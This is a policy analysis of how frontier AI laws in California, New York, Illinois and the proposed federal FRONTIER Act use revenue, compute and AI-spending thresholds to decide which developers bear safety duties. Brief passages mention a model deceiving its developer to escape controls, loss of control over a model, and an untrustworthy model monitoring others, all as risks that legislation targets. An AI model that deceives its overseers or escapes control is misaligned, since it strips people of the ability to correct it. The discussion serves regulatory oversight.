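| Publish a basic report with each new or substantially modified model | Compute alone | Compute alone | Compute alone |
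| Report critical safety incidents | Compute alone, within 15 days | Compute alone, within 72 hours | Compute alone, within 72 hours |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Compute alone | Compute alone | Compute alone |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | Both | Both | Both |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each model | Both | Both | Both |
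| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Both | Both | Both |
| Give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns | Both | None | Both |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | None | Both | Both |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | None | None | Both |

The duties that apply on the basis of compute alone are cheap. The basic report lists the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. If that took a lawyer 20 hours at the rate Rinehart uses, it would cost about $2,000. Incident reporting costs little unless there is an incident, and the duty to be truthful adds no cost. The duties that also depend on revenue include the ones that need permanent staff: maintaining a safety framework, assessing each model for catastrophic risks and undergoing an audit.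 SB 1047 tied all its duties to the same $100 million condition, whereas here the expensive duties depend on revenue and most of the cheap ones don't.

On this reading, compute determines whether a developer has the kind of model the law targets, and revenue determines how much the developer must do. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a similar arrangement. This reading also explains why the three legislatures applied the heavier duties only to developers that meet both thresholds. If revenue were meant as evidence of danger, a rich company that trained a smaller model would also be worth watching, but none of the laws covers it.

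### Duties that fit badly

Enforcement fits this division worst. In California and New York, the civil penalties for missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue must report an incident that its model caused, but it faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't. Ability to pay is a reason to fine smaller companies less, but not to exempt them, particularly when they hide an accident. Both laws already let the amount vary with the severity of the violation.

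The baseline duties also produce very little information about danger, and the basic report includes nothing about what the model could do if misused. All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same four parts, three of which require that someone has already been hurt or that a catastrophic harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A state will therefore usually learn that a small developer's model is dangerous only after it has done damage. Casper and colleagues defended crude thresholds for duties that produce information, but the three laws impose most of those duties only on developers above the revenue threshold.

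Some of that information would have taken little extra work to publish. Large frontier developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and the assessment costs much more than the summary. A startup that has already tested whether its model can help people make biological weapons could add a paragraph on the results to its basic report in an afternoon, but no law requires it to. Legislators could have required every frontier developer to publish the results of any tests it had chosen to run, without making the tests mandatory.

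Registration raises the same problem. New York's disclosure statement asks for the company's names and addresses, a list of major owners and three contacts, which a seven-person startup could provide in a day. A regulator worried about dangerous models would want this from every frontier developer, if only to know whom to call. The fee is a better reason for the revenue test. New York divides the cost of its oversight office pro rata among the large frontier developers. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would owe $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20 percent for one with $10 million. But the state could have registered every frontier developer and charged only the large ones.

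The most serious omission concerns security. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy), and the developer must follow it. A frontier developer with less revenue has no such duty. Good security is expensive, so the capacity rationale can explain the exemption. But a stolen model is equally useful to a thief whatever its developer's revenue, and thieves would presumably prefer to steal from the company with weaker defences.

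Each state has a way to revisit these choices. New York's oversight office must report every year from 2028, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency from 2029, on incidents and any changes they recommend to the law. California directs a state department to review the definitions themselves, and a separate Illinois bill, *SB3312*, would have done the same. The New York and Illinois reports may not reveal much about small developers, because the agencies will learn about catastrophic risks mainly from risk assessments, framework documents and, in Illinois, audits, all from companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

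## Federal proposals that combine revenue with AI spending

The three state laws have a threshold for a developer's revenue but none for its AI spending. The leading proposal in Congress has both, so its drafters had to choose between a joint test, which requires a developer to meet both thresholds, and an alternative test, which requires only one.

### Joint and alternative tests

If a revenue condition and an AI spending condition would each wrongly exempt one in ten of the developers the law ought to cover, and their mistakes were unrelated, a test requiring both would miss 19 percent of those developers (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), while a test requiring either would miss 1 percent. If each condition also wrongly covered one in ten of the developers the law should leave alone, requiring both would cover 1 percent of them and requiring either would cover 19 percent. In practice the mistakes are related,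 because companies that spend a lot often earn a lot, so the differences between the tests would be smaller.

Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion, spends $1.2 billion a year on AI for three years, trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and sells nothing. Suppose also that a law sets thresholds of $500 million in annual revenue and $1 billion in annual AI spending. The law would cover the laboratory if meeting either threshold is enough, but not if a company must meet both.

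Exempting the laboratory is a mistake under both the risk rationale and the capacity rationale. Its spending is fairly good evidence that it can build a dangerous model, and its lack of customers is hardly any evidence that it can't. It can also afford to comply, because it still has $1.4 billion and the illustrative compliance cost of $1.5 million a year equals about eleven hours of its spending.

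There is still a principled argument for a joint test. If spending indicates that a developer may be dangerous and revenue indicates that it can afford to comply, a law that requires both thresholds to be met applies only where its duties are worthwhile and affordable. But the two measures overlap, because heavy spending that continues from year to year is also good evidence that a company has money.

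A law that covers any company with either high revenue or high AI spending would cover a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue and a small AI team. The law therefore also needs a condition that gives a reason to regulate the company, such as a compute threshold. It would then cover only developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have either high revenue or high AI spending.

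### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill uses tests that combine revenue with AI spending. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Conditions | Main duties it adds |
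|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use; register and pay a fee |
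| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed organisation to keep assessing whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The dollar figures cover the preceding 36 months, include affiliates, and are reassessed on the first day of each month. The $50 million threshold is therefore very low, averaging $16.7 million a year, a thirtieth of the state laws' $500 million annual threshold. Any frontier developer with a moderately successful product would exceed it.

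The spending condition therefore largely determines which developers fall in the large tier. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $190 million at the rental price used earlier. A developer that trained one such model could stay below $1 billion only if the run made up more than 19 percent of its AI spending over three years. If the final run is only a tenth of the cost, as Appenzeller and Perault think it can be, the total would be $1.9 billion. Most developers that train such a model from scratch would probably also meet the spending condition, at least at current prices.

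The revenue condition exempts only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI but have no more than $50 million in total revenue, such as the hypothetical laboratory. Neither rationale supports exempting them. The $50 million threshold is also a poor measure of what a company can afford, because a compliance cost of $1.5 million a year would be 9 percent of average annual revenue for a company at that threshold. If such a company can pay comfortably, it is because investors are funding at least $333 million a year of AI development.

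The laboratory might even meet the revenue condition through interest on its unspent money. At 4 percent, it would earn more than $300 million over the three years, and the bill doesn't define "gross revenues". Company accounts usually list interest separately from revenue, so the interest probably wouldn't count, but whether the bill covers a laboratory with billions of dollars shouldn't depend on an accounting convention.

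In the top tier, the revenue condition matters much more. A company that spends $4 billion a year on AI and takes in $1 billion a year will have spent $12 billion after three years. That exceeds the $10 billion condition, but its $3 billion in revenue keeps it in the middle tier. An auditor would check whether the company follows its own safety framework, but nobody would have to assess whether the framework is any good, as a licensed organisation does in the top tier. The company has had to raise $9 billion from investors or lenders, so it can plainly afford that assessment.

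### What counts as AI spending

The definition of AI development spending covers money paid for development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, whether the company treats it as a running cost or as an investment. A developer that buys $600 million of chips for training can't reduce the total by spreading the purchase over the chips' working life.

Counting security and safety tests toward a $1 billion spending threshold fits the capacity rationale better than the risk rationale. A developer that spends $960 million on building models and $50 million on those tests passes the threshold because of its safety work, which doesn't make its models more dangerous. But the safety spending does show that the company has money.

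The definition also covers money paid for any kind of AI, so a carmaker's self-driving research would count in full. The compute threshold excludes most carmakers, but one that trained a single frontier model could reach the large tier mainly through its spending on self-driving research. Donated computing appears not to count, because the developer pays nothing for it, though it would have counted under SB 1047. A non-profit laboratory could therefore build a powerful model with donated chips and stay in the lowest tier, which makes sense if the aim is to spare developers without money.

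### Duties without a dollar condition

The bill's most drastic power applies to any frontier developer, regardless of revenue or AI spending. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict work on a model, or the model's use, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order on a new finding. An order would also cover models that anyone subject to it made by fine-tuning the original model, or by training on that model's outputs after receiving the order. Penalties for violating an order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

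This follows the risk rationale closely, and it avoids SB 1047's mistake of exempting small developers from a prohibition that they could easily obey.

The government still has to find out about the danger. A licensed assessor must tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but only developers in the top tier have to hire one, so the Secretary would depend mainly on incident reports for the others. The bill improves on the state laws here because its definition of a critical safety incident includes any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control over the model, even if nobody has been hurt. If someone stole the invented laboratory's model, the department would hear of it before the thief had used it.

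Small developers would also face real penalties, unlike in California and New York. The federal bill allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, whatever the developer's size. A startup with $10 million left could in theory owe all of it if one report were ten days late. The bill doesn't tell courts to consider what the developer can pay when setting the amount.

The report that accompanies each model must include the results of any risk assessment that the developer carried out under its safety framework, but only large developers must have a framework. A smaller developer that wrote one voluntarily would apparently have to publish its assessment results, which gives small developers a reason not to write one.

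### A risk criterion for dollar figures

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act is unusual because it explicitly ties dollar thresholds to risk. It lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary must set each one at the level best calculated to "encompass the artificial intelligence models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk" and to leave out the rest. The Under Secretary must also review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasoning.

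The instruction is workable for spending. If evidence shows by 2029 that developers spending $1 billion to $2 billion on AI over three years build only models that everyone has learned to handle safely, the Under Secretary could raise the large tier's spending condition to $2 billion. Because spending is some evidence of danger, though imperfect, findings about dangerous models can help determine where to set the threshold.

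It is hard to see what evidence the Under Secretary would use to change the revenue condition. Suppose two companies have each spent $1.5 billion on AI and trained identical models, but one has $150 million in revenue over three years and the other has $250 million. Raising the revenue condition to $200 million would exempt the first company but not the second. To justify the change, the Under Secretary would have to find that developers with revenue between $50 million and $200 million don't present catastrophic risk, even though each has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

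The best argument for treating revenue as evidence of danger is that it reflects how widely people use a developer's models, but the bill counts all revenue, including what affiliates earn from other businesses. Its definition of catastrophic risk also covers developing and storing a model, and a stolen model or an uncontrolled one inside a laboratory can do damage even if the developer has no customers.

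An official who applied the criterion honestly would probably conclude that no revenue figure separates dangerous developers from safe ones. That would be a reason to remove the revenue condition, but she may only raise the threshold. She could leave it unchanged or adjust it for inflation, which the bill lists as a factor to consider. Five years of 3 percent inflation would raise $50 million to about $58 million, which would change very little.

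Because the Under Secretary can only raise thresholds, she can also carry out only half of the instruction, releasing harmless developers but not bringing in dangerous ones. The bill's list of factors includes advances in algorithms and hardware, which are mostly reasons to lower thresholds because they let developers build an equally dangerous model with less compute and money. If she found that developers spending less than the threshold had become dangerous, she would have to ask Congress to act. It isn't clear that she could even reverse a mistaken increase.

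The criterion is also the same for every tier. Read literally, it would put every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk in all three tiers (frontier, large and very large), so the tiers would merge. The drafters presumably wanted heavier duties for greater risks, but they didn't write that down. The list of factors does include the effect of a change on companies in the upper tiers, which leaves some room to consider their costs.

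SB 1047's rule for updates separated the two rationales. Here the criterion reflects the risk rationale, while the joint test and the ban on lowering the thresholds protect developers from wider coverage. The drafters seem to have wanted the dollar figures both to reflect risk and to protect developers.

### From $500 million in June to $50 million in July

Seven weeks earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had released a discussion draft of a much longer bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft's test for large frontier developers was essentially the same as the states'. It used a single dollar figure, more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. An article on Mondaq specifies that the figure is annual.

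According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft differed from the state laws in its lowest tier, where even an ordinary "frontier developer" had to have more than $50 million in gross revenue. The invented laboratory would therefore have had no duties as a frontier developer, not even to report an accident. In July the sponsors removed that condition from the lowest tier and put the $50 million figure in the tier above, next to the new spending condition.

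The table shows the effect on three invented developers, each of which has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Developer | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI | Light duties | No duties | Light duties |
| Startup that earns $60 million and spends $500 million on AI a year | Light duties | Light duties | Large-developer duties |
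| Retailer that earns $50 billion and spends $250 million on AI a year | Large-developer duties | Large-developer duties | Light duties |

The change shifts the heavier duties from the retailer to the startup, and more generally from companies that earn a lot to companies that spend a lot on AI. Under the risk rationale this is an improvement, because the startup does far more AI work. The capacity rationale supports the change less well, because although both companies can afford to comply, the startup's spare money comes from investors who could stop funding it.

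The sponsors also narrowed the most demanding duty. The June draft required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed verifier, with a new audit and assessment every six months. In July they kept licensed assessors for the very large tier and required only an ordinary annual audit for the large tier. The case for limiting the most expensive duty to richer developers was stronger once the lower spending condition covered companies such as the startup.

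None of the sponsors quoted when they introduced the bill explained why they had dropped the $500 million test, but *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) contains two hints. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, argued that "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with helping to produce a bill that "reflects how this technology works and where it's headed".

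Franklin gives the capacity rationale, and Peters's remark sounds closer to the risk rationale, though he didn't mention thresholds. Franklin's argument explains why the bill should have a dollar threshold, but not why spending should largely replace revenue as the test, since a $500 million revenue test would spare small companies even more reliably. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", which suggests that the sponsors saw spending as the main condition and revenue as a supplement.

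### Anthropic's alternative test

In 2026, Anthropic, which would itself fall under any of these rules, proposed a policy framework and draft bill that would cover companies with either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The hypothetical laboratory would qualify through its spending even if it sold nothing.

Counting only revenue from AI would also stop the retailer in the table from meeting the revenue condition through its grocery sales, which count under the state laws. AI revenue is slightly better evidence of danger than gross revenue. But counting it separately creates another accounting dispute, because a company that includes an AI assistant in a $30 software subscription has to decide how much of the $30 to attribute to the assistant.

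If the FRONTIER Act had joined its two dollar conditions with "or" instead of "and", it would have covered the laboratory, but its sponsors would also have had to raise the revenue figure. At the current $50 million, an "or" test would cover almost every frontier developer with a product. Anthropic's $500 million makes more sense when revenue alone can trigger the duties.

### One figure for the whole company

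Ball and Ramakrishnan would not use a revenue threshold. Their illustrative trigger, $1 billion a year in AI spending, is meant to serve both rationales. A high enough figure spares startups and small technology companies and directs the government's limited staff and expertise to the few companies at the frontier.

Their argument about risk rests on dangers that arise from a company as a whole rather than from any one model. A developer may guard an important training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it. It may have one model that is very capable of acting on its own but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does know about them, and the two may be dangerous when used together. Or it may use an untrustworthy model to build and monitor other models. A threshold for each model would miss much of this danger, while a company's total spending at least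 identifies the organisations where such problems are likely to matter most.

They also explain why the law they propose doesn't depend directly on dangerous behaviour. If finding a dangerous capability brought a developer under the law, developers would have a reason not to look for one. A developer can't avoid a spending threshold by failing to test its models.

Their trigger also counts spending planned for the current year, which answers the objection that money already spent on training is no longer available for compliance. A company that plans to spend $1 billion this year must have the money or expect to raise it. If compliance cost $1.5 million, it would add 0.15 percent to that budget. The FRONTIER Act counts only past spending. A company that spent $1 billion 30 months ago and has since shrunk could still count as a large frontier developer if its sales since then came to just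 over $50 million.

Both thresholds use a figure of $1 billion, but the federal bill counts spending over 36 months, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count it annually. A company that spends $400 million a year would reach $1.2 billion under the bill but stay well below their annual figure. But their definition has no compute condition, so it could cover a company that builds capable models with less than 10^26 operations. They suggest that a law could combine 10^26 operations with a company's annual spending, and call such mixed designs a possible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers resemble that combination with a revenue condition added.

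Developers might try to evade a company-wide threshold by splitting their research among several companies, each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in other areas of law. In labour law, for example, they can treat closely connected companies as one employer, and in company law a court can sometimes hold owners responsible for what their company owes. Splitting up a frontier company would also be easy to notice because there are so few of them.

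This is a good answer to splitting if the law defines affiliates properly. The FRONTIER Act describes an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent that owns a laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting error, but it would matter for a laboratory whose parent earns the revenue or pays the bills. This answer also doesn't prevent relabelling. A company close to $1 billion could describe some of its research as product engineering, which outsiders would find harder to spot than a new subsidiary.

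Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that their trigger may miss dangerous developers behind the frontier. If powerful capabilities spread widely, developers spending far less than $1 billion could make models that help people build biological weapons. They suggest a separate company-based regime if only a few such firms exist, but doubt that the number would stay small for long. They argue that strict rules on possessing and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and admit that for regulating these systems "we do not have any very good answer".

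They argue in defence that frontier companies would still need their own rules in such a world. This is a persuasive case for the threshold, but it means that a developer below $1 billion is exempt because the law targets frontier companies, not because anyone has shown that its models are safe.

### The bill in December 2026

The missed developers matter more under the FRONTIER Act because the bill would also limit state law. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban would protect anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, not only the developers the bill regulates. A company whose dangerous model used 5 × 10^25 operations would have no federal duties under the bill, and states could not add a disclosure rule of their own. The retailer in the table would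 keep its light federal duties but would no longer owe the states a safety framework.

Trahan has since changed her mind about this part. On 19 November she released a new summary under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could then cover developers that fall below the federal thresholds. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

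None of these reported changes concerns the dollar thresholds, but the full text was not public at the end of November. A new Congress begins in January with Democratic majorities in both chambers, and sponsors must then reintroduce any unfinished bill. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still legislating in the absence of a comprehensive federal law.

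## Developers on whom the two rationales disagree

Most developers would get the same treatment under either rationale. The choice matters when a developer's money doesn't match the danger it poses, and five kinds of developer show how that happens.

### A capable model made cheaply

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, and estimated in its technical report that training cost $5.576 million. This figure is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers the official training run, including post-training, but DeepSeek acknowledged that it leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also leaves out salaries and, because it assumes rented chips, the price of buying them. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at an illustrative $30,000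 each, or about eleven times the published figure.

DeepSeek made R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, by training V3 further. It later put the cost of that extra training at about $294,000.

At the chip speed assumed earlier, training V3 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the American threshold. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless list R1 among the most capable models of March 2025, next to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Under the risk rationale, a regulator would want to ask DeepSeek the same questions as Anthropic and OpenAI. General ability doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it is the reason for asking, even when the training run was cheap.

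Under the capacity rationale, the case for an exemption depends on whose money counts. It looks strong if only V3's published cost counts, since the illustrative compliance cost of $1.5 million a year is 27 percent of that figure. But DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which has the same founder and paid for DeepSeek's research. A developer with that backing can afford a safety framework. The published cost is therefore a bad guide under both rationales, because it makes the model look weaker and its developer look poorer than they are.

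### A model copied from another

Copying some of a model's abilities can cost little. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for perhaps a few thousand dollars by training Meta's Llama on R1's output. The danger of a copy depends largely on whether people can already download the original. If they can, the copy adds only whatever the new developer changed, such as removing a safeguard or adding data on viruses. If the original is available only through a company's website, where the company can watch for misuse, a copy puts some of its abilities into a file whose use nobody can monitor. The risk rationale therefore gives much more reason to worry about copies of closed models than about ordinary fine-tuning of open ones.

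The capacity rationale depends on who made the copy. A student and a company like Google could both do the same $1,000 run, but only Google could easily pay for an audit, so the cost of the run doesn't distinguish them.

New York came closest to covering copies, with a clause on distilled models in the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). The AI Alliance's *RAISE Act Campaign*, a web page opposing the bill, says that developers who spent more than $5 million on such a model had duties under it. The page omits the bill's $100 million condition on total spending, which the law firm Hunton explains in its summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

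The clause also defined distillation narrowly. The copy had to be smaller than the original and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a copy of the same size, or one that kept only the original's hacking ability, might not have been covered. The original also had to have used more than 10^26 operations, which R1 had not. DeepSeek's distilled Llama would have been exempt for three separate reasons.

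### A laboratory with money and no customers

Safe Superintelligence is a real counterpart to the last section's hypothetical laboratory, which spends a fortune and sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024 and said it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It raised $1 billion that September and had reportedly raised another $2 billion by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. It may have raised and spent much more since then, and it hasn't published the size of its training runs.

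As with the hypothetical laboratory, both rationales support covering the company, but the revenue test exempts it. Having no customers rules out some kinds of harm, such as misuse by the public, but not theft or loss of control. If the company had kept half of the $3 billion and earned 4 percent interest on it, a year's interest would be $60 million, forty times the illustrative compliance cost.

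California's law seems intended to cover such a company, although its revenue threshold doesn't. The California Department of Technology, which must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, says the statute requires it to consider updating the definition of "large frontier developer" so that it applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". That phrase doesn't limit resources to revenue. If Safe Superintelligence has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the department would have a good reason to recommend adding a test of funding or AI spending.

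### A university or public laboratory

In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They trained that version on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of the American threshold.

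Under the risk rationale, it doesn't matter that professors built the model. That rationale would exempt Apertus if its abilities are well behind the frontier, and it would cover a university model that matched the frontier, especially since a university that publishes everything cannot withdraw the model later.

It is harder to say whether a university can afford to comply. ETH Zurich is a rich institution, but a research group inside it may depend on grants restricted to specific projects and have no money for a lawyer. Any test based on training cost would overstate such a group's resources if the group used public computing, just as SB 1047 would have done with donated chips. California plans to provide public computing through CalCompute if the Legislature funds the cluster.

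Some of these laws exempt government laboratories. New York's June 2025 text covered only nongovernmental persons, as did SB 1047, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act instead exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. Neither rationale supports a blanket exemption for governments, which can build dangerous models and can afford to test them. The practical defence of an exemption is that a government can give its own laboratories orders without passing a law.

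### A large company from another industry

In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on about 569 billion tokens, roughly half of them from financial documents. The same calculation gives about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, less than a five-hundredth of the threshold. Bloomberg takes in more than $10 billion a year, so it could pay for any duty in any of the laws, but there was no sign that its model could help anyone do anything terrible. The risk rationale therefore gives no reason to regulate the company, and the capacity rationale shows only that it could comply if there were some other reason to regulate it.

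Bommasani and colleagues call generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable" for AI, with DeepSeek and companies like Bloomberg in mind, though they don't name the latter. They argue that many small organisations can develop influential and potentially risky models, and that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by some ordinary measures, such as head count. A law that applied only to companies with more than 10,000 employees would probably have missed all three in 2025. It would also have covered huge companies in other industries that were only exploring AI, because a company-wide measure doesn't separate out the AI work.

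The laws in California, New York and Illinois address half of this warning. Their revenue test applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, so it can't catch a bank that is trying out a small model. But adding a revenue test to a compute test can only exempt developers, so the laws can still miss a small developer with a powerful model. DeepSeek is a slightly awkward example of a small developer. It had few employees, but it had thousands of chips and a hedge fund behind it, so a measure of company resources that included AI spending and affiliates might well have covered it.

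### The five under four laws

The table's second column gives the result based on published facts. The other columns show what each measure would require if the developer trained a model just above 10^26 operations, at a cost of $190 million. For the copied model, the assumption is instead that a startup spent $1 million fine-tuning another developer's model of that size. The table does not address whether American authorities could enforce these laws against foreign developers.

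| Developer | On published facts | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3) | No duties under any of the four | All duties | All duties | Too little known: no published revenue | Too little known: no published revenue or total AI spending |
| Copied or fine-tuned model (R1-Distill-Llama-70B) | No duties under any of the four | None, read literally | None | Apparently none | Unclear; light duties at most |
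| Safe Superintelligence | Too little known: no published compute | All duties | All duties | Light duties | Light duties |
| Swiss universities (Apertus) | No duties under any of the four | Unclear: a public body may not be a "person" | None for academic research | Unclear: state funding may not be revenue | Light duties |
| Bloomberg (BloombergGPT) | No duties under any of the four | All duties | All duties | All duties | Probably light duties: AI spending not published |

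On published facts, the dollar thresholds don't change which developers these laws cover, because the compute test already exempts every developer that has released enough information to judge, including DeepSeek. The objection that these laws miss cheap, capable models therefore applies first to the compute threshold. Even the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders apply only to models above that threshold.

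In the hypothetical columns, SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act put Safe Superintelligence and Bloomberg in the same class because each had bought an identical training run. SB 53 separates them and gives Bloomberg the heavier duties, even though Safe Superintelligence is more likely to build something dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would probably give both companies light duties. Both can afford an audit, so their ability to comply doesn't explain why SB 53 treats them differently.

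### The poor but dangerous developer

None of the five is quite the hardest case, which is a developer that really is poor and really is dangerous. One way to decide it is to compare what the law would prevent with what it would cost:

cover the developer if: expected harm avoided > compliance cost + (chance that it gives up × value lost if it does)

Suppose that a ten-person startup has built a model with a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and that complying with the law would halve that chance. The expected harm avoided is 0.25 percent of $1 billion, or $2.5 million a year. Compliance costs $1.5 million. There is also a 10 percent chance that the startup gives up because of the law, and its work is worth $20 million a year to its customers and investors, so the expected loss is $2 million. The law would cost $3.5 million to avoid $2.5 million of harm, so the startup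 should be exempt.

If the chance of disaster were 1 in 50 instead, the law would avoid $10 million of harm at the same cost, and the startup should be covered. The break-even point is a yearly risk of 0.7 percent, about 1 in 143. (A startup that gives up also stops being dangerous and stops paying for compliance, but including this wouldn't change either answer.)

If the startup can't pay at all, the law is certain to close it. The law then costs the full $20 million that the startup's work is worth and removes all of the danger. At a 1 in 200 risk, it avoids $5 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs. At 1 in 20, it avoids $50 million, and the startup should close. Inability to pay matters in this calculation because it raises the chance that the developer gives up, but it can never count for more than the work is worth, so a large enough danger outweighs it.

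Poverty doesn't settle the matter, for two further reasons. First, a startup with $10 million can lose at most $10 million in court, however much damage it does, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful than it gives Google. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and usually treat this as an argument for safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Second, if the startup's work is worth $20 million a year, investors should be willing to put up another $1.5 million to keep it going. Sometimes they won't, because they can't capture most of the benefit or because they misjudge it. But "we can't afford to comply" may also mean that the people closest to the company don't think its work is worth the money.

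The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, already contains a similar comparison. It would require licensed assessors to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. But this standard would apply only to very large developers, and only after other tests have established which developers are covered.

Nobody knows the probabilities. The answer for the startup changes somewhere between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50, and experts could easily disagree by more than that. The calculation still shows what an exemption assumes. A legislator who exempts this startup on grounds of cost assumes that its yearly risk is below 0.7 percent, and may not want to assume that about every small developer.

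William Brock and David Evans give a more general defence of lighter rules for small firms in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985). They argue that when the fixed costs of compliance weigh more heavily on small firms, lighter rules for them can be better for society as a whole, provided that strict rules for many small firms would cost a lot and prevent little harm. This reasoning suits small workshops that each produce a little smoke, but it fits AI models poorly, because a ten-person company can publish a file that a million people download, and the harm the file might do has little to do with the company's sales. Tiers also give firms a reason to stay just below the threshold.

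### Finding the one dangerous startup

The calculation changes when a law has to treat many startups alike. Suppose there are forty, of which thirty-nine are harmless and one has a 10 percent yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage. Covering that one would avoid $50 million of harm for $3.5 million. Covering all forty would cost $140 million, so exempting them all is better if the regulator can't tell which one is dangerous. But tests that cost $500,000 per startup, roughly The Future Society's estimate for evaluating a model of 10^24 operations, would find the dangerous one for $20 million. Covering only that startup would then bring the total cost to $23.5 million, less than the $50 million of harm avoided. Much of the case for any remedy therefore depends on whether it helps find the dangerous startup.

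The most familiar remedy is to give small developers lighter duties, as the three state laws already do. Bommasani and colleagues mention a workplace safety rule that exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs but still requires them to report a worker's death. Their report suggests other ways to reduce costs for AI developers. Companies already produce much of the information the public would want, so publishing it costs them little. A regulator could also excuse a developer from some mandatory reporting if it did enough testing before release and published a summary. Users can report problems at no cost to the developer, and California and the FRONTIER Act both provide a way for the public to do so.

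This works well for the thirty-nine harmless startups. The main objection is that the fortieth is dangerous and needs the expensive duties. If a startup can't afford proper security, someone may steal its model, and even a prompt report would come too late to prevent the theft.

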